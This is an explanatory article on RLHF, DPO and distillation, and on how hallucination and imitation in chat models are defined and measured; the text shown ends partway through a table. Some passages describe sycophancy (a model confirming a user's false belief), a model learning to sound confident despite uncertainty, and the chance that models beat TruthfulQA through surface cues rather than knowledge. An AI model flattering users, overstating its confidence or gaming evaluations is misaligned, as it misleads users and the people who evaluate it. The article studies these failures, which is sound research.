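# Hallucination and imitation in chat models trained with RLHF, and what direct preference training changes

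## How chat models are trained, and what the claim says

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT made chat models famous in 2022. They have two well-known faults. They hallucinate, meaning they state as fact things that are false or that the text they are working from does not support. They also imitate the style, and sometimes the mistakes, of the text they trained on. Much of the argument about both faults concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred.

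A common claim about the early chat models is that RLHF left them copying and making things up, without making their answers clearly better, and that newer methods that learn directly from people's preferences have fixed this. The best known of these methods is direct preference optimization (DPO). The claim mixes up several stages of training that reward quite different things. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of these stages, describing how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

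### Predicting the next word

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers gather a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and train a neural network to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The network assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly.

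Plausible continuations are often useless as answers. Lecture slides from Linköping University (2024) reproduce an OpenAI example in which GPT-3 was given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." It responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and three more requests, about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were a line from a random web page, where it could easily belong to a list of exercises. *Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025) reproduces a shorter example from a textbook, in which a model given "Translate to French: The small dog" added that the small dog crossed the road.

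Training a model to predict text can also make its answers less accurate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good assistant should have information about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A model that matched its training text closely enough would do roughly that.

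### Copying example answers

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called behaviour cloning. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, to write good answers to prompts, and collected answers for about 13,000 prompts. Training then raises the probability of each token in a written answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the same loss as in pretraining, applied to different text. After enough examples, the model responds to the moon prompt with an explanation of the moon landing instead of a list of further requests.

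The loss measures only the probability of the labeler's exact words. If a labeler began an answer with "In 1969", the loss falls when the model gives those tokens more probability. It does not distinguish between probability given to "In the late 1960s", which is true, and probability given to "In 1989". The training also never shows the model a bad answer marked as bad. Ouyang and colleagues found that, in their own runs, copying labelers less accurately could still go with better answers. After one pass through the examples, their SFT models began to get worse at predicting example answers held back from training, but continuing to 16 passes in total produced answers that people rated higher.

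### Preference pairs and the reward model

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and preference training makes use of this. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine model answers to the same prompt and had them rank the answers. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair consists of the prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

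In an invented example for the moon prompt, a labeler compares two answers. The first reads, "In 1969 two astronauts walked on the moon while a third flew around it in their spaceship." The second reads, "Three brave astronauts flew to the moon, and all three bounced about on it like kangaroos!" The first is correct, since Michael Collins stayed in orbit, but a labeler with a six-year-old in mind may well prefer the second.

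From such pairs developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by removing the last layer, the one that produces tokens, so that it put out a score. For one pair the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

In this formula, x is the prompt, and r(x, chosen) and r(x, rejected) are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which σ of the score difference is the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. If both answers score the same, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the loss drops to 0.31, and if it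 scores one point lower, the loss rises to 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score has no meaning by itself. Truth affects the formula only through the labeler's choices. If the labeler prefers the answer with the kangaroos, training raises that answer's score even though it counts one moonwalker too many. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to consider truthfulness, but told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The labels were also noisy. Two labelers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, and reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose comparisons they had not been trained on.

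### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last stage the language model practises on its own. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the parameters. Tokens from answers that scored better than expected become more likely, tokens from answers that scored worse become less likely, and PPO keeps each update small. The cycle then repeats with fresh answers. Training aims to maximise

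average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

where y is an answer that the model itself has just written to prompt x, and r(x, y) is its score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer. π₀(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it, the reference model being a frozen copy of the SFT model from which this stage started. The average runs over prompts and over the model's own answers. Averaged in this way, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero while the two models agree and grows as they drift apart.

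The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If an answer scores 1 and training has raised its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. The penalty is then about 0.23 at β = 0.1, which is less than the score, and about 2.3 at β = 1, which is more. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards strange answers that happen to score well, or towards a single high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into the training, because PPO alone had made the model worse at several standard language tasks.

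InstructGPT answered the moon prompt by saying that people went to the moon and sent back pictures so that everyone could see it. The answer has little detail, but it is true and a child could follow it. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin, though InstructGPT had been trained to produce answers that labelers prefer.

The penalty keeps the final model close to the SFT model, which learned by copying. If the SFT model produces a false statement with high probability and labelers do not notice the error, nothing in the objective makes that statement less likely. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Leike wrote that they thought of fine-tuning as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had, with little room to teach new ones, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That was a fair description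 of such a light recipe, but Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (published in print in July 2026) argues that it fits recent frontier models much less well. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, already used about a million example answers and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

DPO optimizes the same objective, reward minus β times drift, but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses a single loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

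### Four statements in one claim

Taken apart, the claim makes four statements, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Early training made models copy.
2. Early training made models hallucinate.
3. Early training did not clearly improve their answers.
4. Direct preference methods change this.

The claim about copying is true of SFT almost by definition. It is still unclear what else a model picks up from its examples along with the good answers, and whether preference training adds further imitation. Testing the claim about hallucination requires comparing the model before and after each stage, because a model that invents facts after RLHF may have done so since pretraining or may have started during SFT.

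Whether answers improved depends on whether we measure people's approval or correctness. The kangaroo answer does better on approval but worse on correctness. A fair comparison of PPO with DPO, a direct preference method, gives both the same starting model and the same preference pairs. Otherwise, a gain credited to DPO could come from better labels.

RLHF is itself a preference method, so the usual wording of the claim is also wrong to contrast the two, as if the field had moved from one to the other. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) defines preference fine-tuning as training on labelled preference data "either with RL, DPO, or another loss function". PPO and DPO can start from the same preference pairs, and both penalise drift from a reference model. It is therefore more useful to compare copying with preference training first, and then to compare PPO with DPO within preference training.

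### Chat models that never had RLHF

Much of the popular evidence concerns models that had no preference training. In the spring of 2023, several groups released open chat models built on LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and people loosely grouped them with ChatGPT. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 answers written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for less than $600 in total. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) described fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, with the loss computed only on the chatbot's replies. Both recipes were SFT on answers from another model instead of human labelers, with no preference pairs or reward model.

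The confusion is understandable because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF and Vicuna imitated ChatGPT. An imitation can sound like an RLHF model without having been trained with RLHF, so its hallucinations are evidence about imitation rather than RLHF.

Alpaca seems to have matched text-davinci-003 in approval but not in accuracy, though the evidence is slight. In a blind comparison by five of Alpaca's authors, it won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. But Taori and colleagues called hallucination a common failure of Alpaca "even compared to text-davinci-003", and gave as an example its statement that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam (it is Dodoma). They published no count of errors, and without the same questions put to plain LLaMA, nobody can tell whether fine-tuning caused the mistakes or left them in place. The claim that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality is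 even weaker evidence, because GPT-4 judged the answers, there were only 80 questions, and LMSYS itself called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

The cost of data and doubts about the need for RLHF kept preference training out of the open models. The RLHF Book says that many companies were then unsure they needed RLHF at all, that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a popular phrase, and that open groups could not afford preference data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million. Lambert's lecture names StableVicuna as the first open chat model to use PPO.

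These groups began using DPO in late 2023, some months after the paper appeared, with models such as Zephyr. Zephyr was built on Mistral 7B, a newer base model than Alpaca's, and trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs. Anyone who tried Alpaca in March and Zephyr in the autumn would probably have noticed a large improvement. Because Alpaca was trained without RLHF and the base model had also changed, this improvement didn't show that DPO had fixed RLHF, though some users might have drawn that conclusion.

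## What counts as a hallucination, and how it is measured

Alpaca answered that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, which was the capital until 1974. Most people would call this a hallucination, though Alpaca may have repeated what older text contains. Researchers disagree about whether repeating a falsehood from the training text counts as hallucination, so a finding that RLHF or DPO "reduces hallucination" means little until we know which errors the researchers counted.

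On the broad definition used so far, any false or unsupported statement that a model gives as fact is a hallucination.

### Closed-domain and open-domain hallucinations

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In a closed-domain hallucination, the user tells the model to use only a supplied text, and the model adds something the text does not contain. In an open-domain hallucination, the model confidently states something false about the world without referring to any particular text.

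*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a closed-domain example. A news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, but the model incorrectly writes in its summary that the company beat expectations. Other closed-domain hallucinations don't contradict the supplied text and may even be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. If the supplied text gives no date, the model's date is a hallucination even if it is correct.

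Closed-domain errors are easier to catch than open-domain errors because the checker has a source text to compare the answer with. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that there is no statistical reason these errors must occur, since a developer could check each answer against the source and discard the bad ones. OpenAI's internal tests fit this pattern, with GPT-4 scoring 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

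An answer can be true of the world but contradict the text the model was given. In a hypothetical example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. They propose that every test should specify what it treats as true, what information the model had, and which source takes priority when two conflict. This seems right, but few tests do it.

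*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes reserving "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's text, and calling agreement with the world "factuality". Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. If it names Tokyo, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. Alpaca's answer about Tanzania probably wouldn't count as one either.

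Their definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by asking about subjects on Wikipedia, which most models have presumably trained on, and about things that do not exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong. The broad definition is easier to use for comparing a model before and after a stage of training, because anyone can check a statement against real-world facts.

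### Other errors that resemble hallucination

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the training text. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is probably one. The paper contrasts this with GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Nobody writes that wrong answer on the web, and GPT-3 gave it because it had not learned to multiply. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer mistakes of this kind but more imitative ones, because a larger model matches its training text more closely.

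On the broad definition, an imitative falsehood is still a hallucination, but its origin matters here because the claim about early chat models is that they both copy and make things up. Repeating the brain myth is copying, whereas inventing a journal article is making something up. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) is about invented references, so it counts only fabrications like these as hallucinations.

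Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning errors count as hallucinations. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) include the case of a model that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Liu and colleagues would exclude planning mistakes, where the model has the facts right but chooses a bad action. It makes sense to exclude faulty arithmetic steps too, since giving the model more facts would not prevent them.

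A lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is false. Liu and colleagues describe something close to this, in which a model may register its uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. The tests below score only the answer, so they cannot distinguish this from a simple mistake. Lin and colleagues thought it would be hard to establish systematically whether a model "knows" an answer it did not give.

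If a model picks a footballer's name more or less at random and happens to be right, its answer is true and so is not a hallucination. A test that marks answers one by one gives the guess full credit, even though guessing will produce hallucinations on other questions.

Whether the model is stating something as fact also depends on what the user asked for. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a user asks who first travelled to Mars, and the model answers that Sarah Collins did in 2022. That answer is a hallucination, but the same sentence would be fiction if the user had asked for a story about the first person on Mars.

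Hedged answers are harder to mark. "I have no comment" is unhelpful, but it can't be a hallucination because it asserts nothing. Other hedges do make a claim. In a 2022 comparison of newer models, Evans, Lin and Hilton found that InstructGPT often said a question was difficult to settle because the answer depended on several factors. They marked this false when the factors did not explain the difficulty. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is likely true" is too vague to mark, while "X is 70% likely" makes a claim that evidence can count against.

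### Checking answers against a supplied text

The most direct test of closed-domain hallucination is to give people the source and the model's answer and have them mark whatever the source does not support, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. Some researchers ask for one verdict per answer, while others have annotators label each sentence or word. The unit affects the measured rate. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an unsupported statement, about 10% of two-sentence summaries will contain one, as will about 40% of ten-sentence summaries.

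Human marking is slow, so developers often use a model as the judge. OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as well as human markers. The company Vectara trained a model to compare summaries of news articles with the originals. Bang and colleagues report that by December 2024 many of the best chat models had error rates below 5% on Vectara's test, which made them hard to tell apart.

### TruthfulQA

The best-known open-domain test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. One asks whether water can be turned into wine. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions and discarded those that GPT-3 answered correctly every time, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model.

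In the main version, the model writes its own answer and a person judges whether it asserts anything false. A model that always answered "No comment" would be 100% truthful, so the judges also record whether each answer is informative. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

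Lin and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA. To test whether odd phrasing was the cause, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those questions. This is fairly good evidence that the original questions catch imitative falsehoods. TruthfulQA scores therefore measure misconceptions more than invented facts.

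The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which many researchers use because it is cheap to run, has serious faults. Some wrong options can be ruled out without reading the question. For example, if "Jesus turned water into wine" were right, "water can be turned into wine" would be right too, so when only one option is right, the first must be wrong. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6% accuracy without the question.

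*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), from the benchmark's creators, responds to the flaw by offering one true and one false answer to each question. Models scored about the same on the old and new versions, so they had probably not been exploiting the flaw much. The paper also notes that the most capable models now often score highest, and that larger models no longer do worse.

The new version can also be gamed. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging words and the number of negations. Without the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason, shown on the paper's website, is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is partly natural in a test about misconceptions,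 where the right answer is often "No". The result doesn't prove that chat models use these features, but a model could use them to beat chance without knowing anything about the subject. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 of the 790 questions, in which these features are almost useless.

Another benchmark, HaluEval, is much worse. Namjoo and colleagues found that its hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and its correct answers 2.3, so a model could score well just by preferring short answers.

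Models may also have seen the test during training. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found online copies of 47% of the TruthfulQA items they checked, using a search tool that tended to miss copies human checkers could find. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. Lin and colleagues asked an outsider to choose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and the outsider disagreed with them on 7. Bang and colleagues later found official answers that were wrong.

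The version with written answers avoids giveaway options but needs a judge. Lin and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model, called GPT-judge, which agreed with human verdicts 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not been trained on. But Evans and colleagues found that it scored InstructGPT's answers too highly. Hedged answers in GPT-judge's training examples had tended to be true, and InstructGPT hedged a lot. Ouyang and colleagues published scores from this automatic judge, and human marking of a sample gave lower ones. This error is especially misleading for measuring the effect of RLHF because it favours the RLHF model over its base model.

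### FActScore: counting the claims in a long answer

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a single verdict on the whole is too crude. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed breaking each answer into short statements that each carry one piece of information, which they call atomic facts. They tried this on biographies:

1. They asked a model for a biography of each of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and set aside the cases where it declined.
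2. InstructGPT split each biography into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the list.
3. Other annotators marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.
4. For each biography, they divided the number of supported facts by the total number of facts. The FActScore is the average of these fractions.

ChatGPT scored 58%. Scores were lower for obscure people, and claims later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones.

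A fact can be true but unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Annotators can also mislabel facts. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts marked as unsupported in answers from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, and found that 3 were annotation errors. Irrelevant facts also lower the score because they count toward the total.

Marking by hand cost about $4 a biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that looks up passages in Wikipedia and uses a language model to check whether each fact is true. With ChatGPT as the checker, it scored ChatGPT's own biographies at 65%, compared with 58% by hand, mostly because it accepted unsupported facts. Another version came within half a point of the hand-marked score but did worse on PerplexityAI's biographies.

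FActScore doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. Vicuna and Alpaca, at 7 billion parameters each, both scored about 40%, but Vicuna's biographies averaged about 46 facts and Alpaca's about 17. That is roughly 18 supported and 27 unsupported facts per biography for Vicuna, and 7 supported and 10 unsupported for Alpaca. Training that makes answers longer can therefore increase the number of false claims without changing the FActScore.

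Bang and colleagues deal with this by also dividing the number of supported claims by a fixed target of 32. Vicuna would then score about 57% and Alpaca about 22%. Fuller answers score higher on this measure, but the target is arbitrary.

### Short answers and abstention

Questions with a single short answer are much easier to mark. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 of them for a test called SimpleQA. One is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A wrong claim makes the whole answer incorrect even if the model hedges, for example by naming Weghorst and adding that it thinks van Dijk scored too but isn't sure.

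Using three grades instead of two means choosing how to count them. Suppose two models take the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B abstains on 40 and gets 45 right and 15 wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per question (accuracy) | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong answers per question | 50% | 15% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | 50% | 25% |

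A has higher accuracy, but B is better on both error rates. Suppose B is A after extra training, and the only change is that it abstains on 40 questions, of which A answered 5 correctly and 35 incorrectly. One researcher could truthfully report that the training cut hallucinations by 70%, and another that it made the model less accurate.

Wei and colleagues found two real models much like these. GPT-4o answered 38% of questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, and hardly ever abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 35%. GPT-4o scored slightly higher, 38 to 35, on their summary measure, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They point out that a model scoring below 50% on this measure can raise its score by guessing whenever it is at least half sure.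 Subtracting points for wrong answers would remove this incentive.

Errors per attempt can mislead in the other direction. On questions that Bang and colleagues drew from Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 48% of its attempts and Qwen2.5-7B on 85%, which makes Llama look far better. But Llama declined 83% of the questions and correctly answered only 9% of the full set, against 13% for Qwen. To judge whether a training method helped, a reader needs separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

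A language model usually does the grading here as well. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades. They also estimate that about 3% of the questions are themselves faulty. More conversational answers are harder to grade. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports disagreements over numbers that are nearly right and over whether the model had attempted an answer. The grading instructions reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) set a strict standard for numbers. If the correct answer is 120,000, 115,000 passes because it rounds to 120,000, but 113,000 fails.

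### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. The table compares two hypothetical models that each answer 100 questions with the same distribution of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Accuracy of well-calibrated model | Accuracy of overconfident model |
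|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50% | 35% |
| 75% | 40 | 75% | 50% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

The second model's accuracy falls short of its confidence by 15, 25 and 25 points. The average gap over all 100 answers, called the expected calibration error, is 21 points. A single confident lucky guess looks just like knowledge, but this gap reveals repeated guessing, because a model that regularly guesses with 95% confidence will be right much less than 95% of the time.

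Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that gets one question in ten right and always states 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. First, they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated their confidence. Second, they asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. More frequent answers were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy.

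## What imitation means: copying people, copying another model, agreeing with the user

People who say that chat models merely imitate may mean that the models reproduce answers their trainers wrote, repeat errors common on the web, write in the style of a stronger model, or echo the user's opinion. These behaviors have different causes, so a training method could fix one without affecting the others.

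### Four kinds of copying

SFT directly trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. If most labelers answered household questions with three numbered steps and then wished the reader luck, a user who asks how to get candle wax off a tablecloth will probably get an answer with the same format and ending. The advice may still be sound. Developers usually want this copying, and it becomes a fault only when the model picks up something the labelers never meant to teach.

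Models learn popular misconceptions, the imitative falsehoods that TruthfulQA tests for, mostly in pretraining. Asked why bulls charge at a red cape, a model may answer that the colour angers them, when in fact they respond to the cape's movement. Later training stages can reinforce such errors, since a labeler who believes the myth may write it into an example answer or prefer an answer that repeats it.

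A model takes on a stronger model's style when developers use the stronger model's answers as SFT examples. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, asked ChatGPT and their own copy of it how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning method. Both models gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the copy stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic.

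Agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong is called sycophancy. For example, a model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia may confirm that it is Sydney if the user says they are fairly sure of it. Preference training could cause this if labelers tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model might also acquire the habit by copying another model, without any preference training of its own. *Imprinting* (2026) studies how ordinary training on a teacher model's answers passes on the teacher's behavioural tendencies, even to a different base model.

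A single wrong answer can fit more than one of these descriptions. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a model that says so may be repeating a popular error or agreeing with the user. Removing the user's opinion from the prompt helps to distinguish the two, because a model that still answers "Sydney" was not echoing the user. Of the four habits, RLHF could most plausibly create sycophancy. The others usually begin in pretraining or SFT, though RLHF may fail to remove them.

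### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether models like Alpaca and Vicuna had caught up with ChatGPT. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They then fine-tuned the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on amounts of this data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They used SFT alone and computed the loss only on ChatGPT's side of each conversation.

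About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. They saw two answers without knowing which model had written which, and either picked the better one or called them equal. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because that figure includes ties, two identical models would also reach 70% if raters called 40% of the pairs equal, so the result suggests only rough parity.

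Tests with answer keys gave a very different result. Training on the broad mix of conversations brought no improvement in exam questions, programming, school mathematics or factual recall, and sometimes made the models worse. The final version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), gives these scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia:

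| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%, so broad imitation widened the larger LLaMA's gap to ChatGPT from 11 points to 16, even though raters thought the copies were competitive. Broad imitation did help with summarizing news. The 13B model's score for word overlap with human summaries rose from 27.3 to 30.7, compared with 39.9 for ChatGPT.

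The last row of the table comes from a narrower experiment. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers modeled on ten samples. Training the 13B model on these closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT.

I would not read all of these changes as knowledge lost or gained.

 

The benchmark counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches a listed one, so a model that answers in full sentences can lose points even when it is correct. Training on short answers would raise its score. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. The safest reading is that broad imitation added no measurable knowledge.

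### Why the raters missed it

The copies' answers looked like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the copy trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the copy's.

Crowd workers could see all of this at a glance, but finding a false statement about REINFORCE takes expertise or time. Gudibande and colleagues also left out programming prompts because the workers could not reliably check them, so the comparison skipped a subject in which the copies had not improved. Ratings from GPT-4, used as a second judge, showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

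The raters were partly right to give the copies credit. The copies followed instructions far better than the base models, whose output was often off task, and they produced less toxic text.

Better base models helped more than additional imitation data. Ratings soon levelled off as the data grew, but both ratings and benchmark scores rose as the base model grew from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters. The models differed in more than size, since the smallest, GPT-2, was older and had different pretraining text. Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had learned much more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data could not make up the difference. In the first version of their paper, they said that closing the gap would take either better base models or an "unwieldy amount of imitation data". In the final version, they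 put more emphasis on base models and acknowledge that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions.

### Later copies that gained real ability

Training a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" is usually called distillation, and it is now done on a large scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic models on the output of American ones.

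The best reply to the 2023 result came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model R1 writes out a long series of reasoning steps, called a trace, before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, using SFT alone. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 73% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. When they instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, it solved 47%.

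Copying had clearly passed on more than style. Similarly, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 could reason beyond the limits of its base model, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning stayed within them. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, made uneven gains. It beat GPT-4o in the mathematics competition, 29% to 9%, but lost in programming, 17% to 33%.

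The number of examples doesn't explain the difference from 2023. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) improved several base models with only 22,222 worked solutions, about a quarter as many examples as in the ChatGPT mix. Using 500 different problems also worked as well as using 16,000 when the total number of sampled solutions was fixed at about 64,000.

Coverage does seem to matter in a broader sense. R1's traces give direct practice in step-by-step problem solving, and Guo and colleagues tested their student models on mathematics, science and code. In this respect their success resembles the narrow 2023 experiment, in which training on factual questions improved answers to factual questions. But a method for solving problems carries over to new problems, unlike individual facts such as the names of capital cities.

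Yu and colleagues provide good evidence that the students learn a method. They trained some models only on solutions with right answers and others only on solutions with wrong answers. On mathematics tests, the second group achieved 97.7% of the first group's accuracy. One model improved from 13% to 35% on the same problems whose wrong solutions it had trained on. Models also improved on new tests after training only on problems they could already solve, so new facts are unlikely to explain the improvement.

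Training on false data can make a model worse. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, had ChatGPT write explanations for deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained LLaMA 2 on them. The model scored 20% on a broad exam after training on entirely false data and 57% after training on true data. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model may have used some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. This is compatible with the earlier result on failed attempts if those attempts still contain mostly sound steps, whereas Cho's explanations argue for a false conclusion from the start.

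Base models had also improved by 2025, and Gudibande and colleagues had recommended improving them. Some had probably already been trained on other models' output. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. Training the original LLaMA on R1's traces would help separate the effect of the traces from that of the newer base models.

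### What distillation did to factual accuracy

The same distilled models that improved at mathematics often became less accurate on factual questions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared five distilled models with their base models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. The first four were distilled from R1.

| Distilled model | SimpleQA, before and after | TriviaQA, before and after |
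|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
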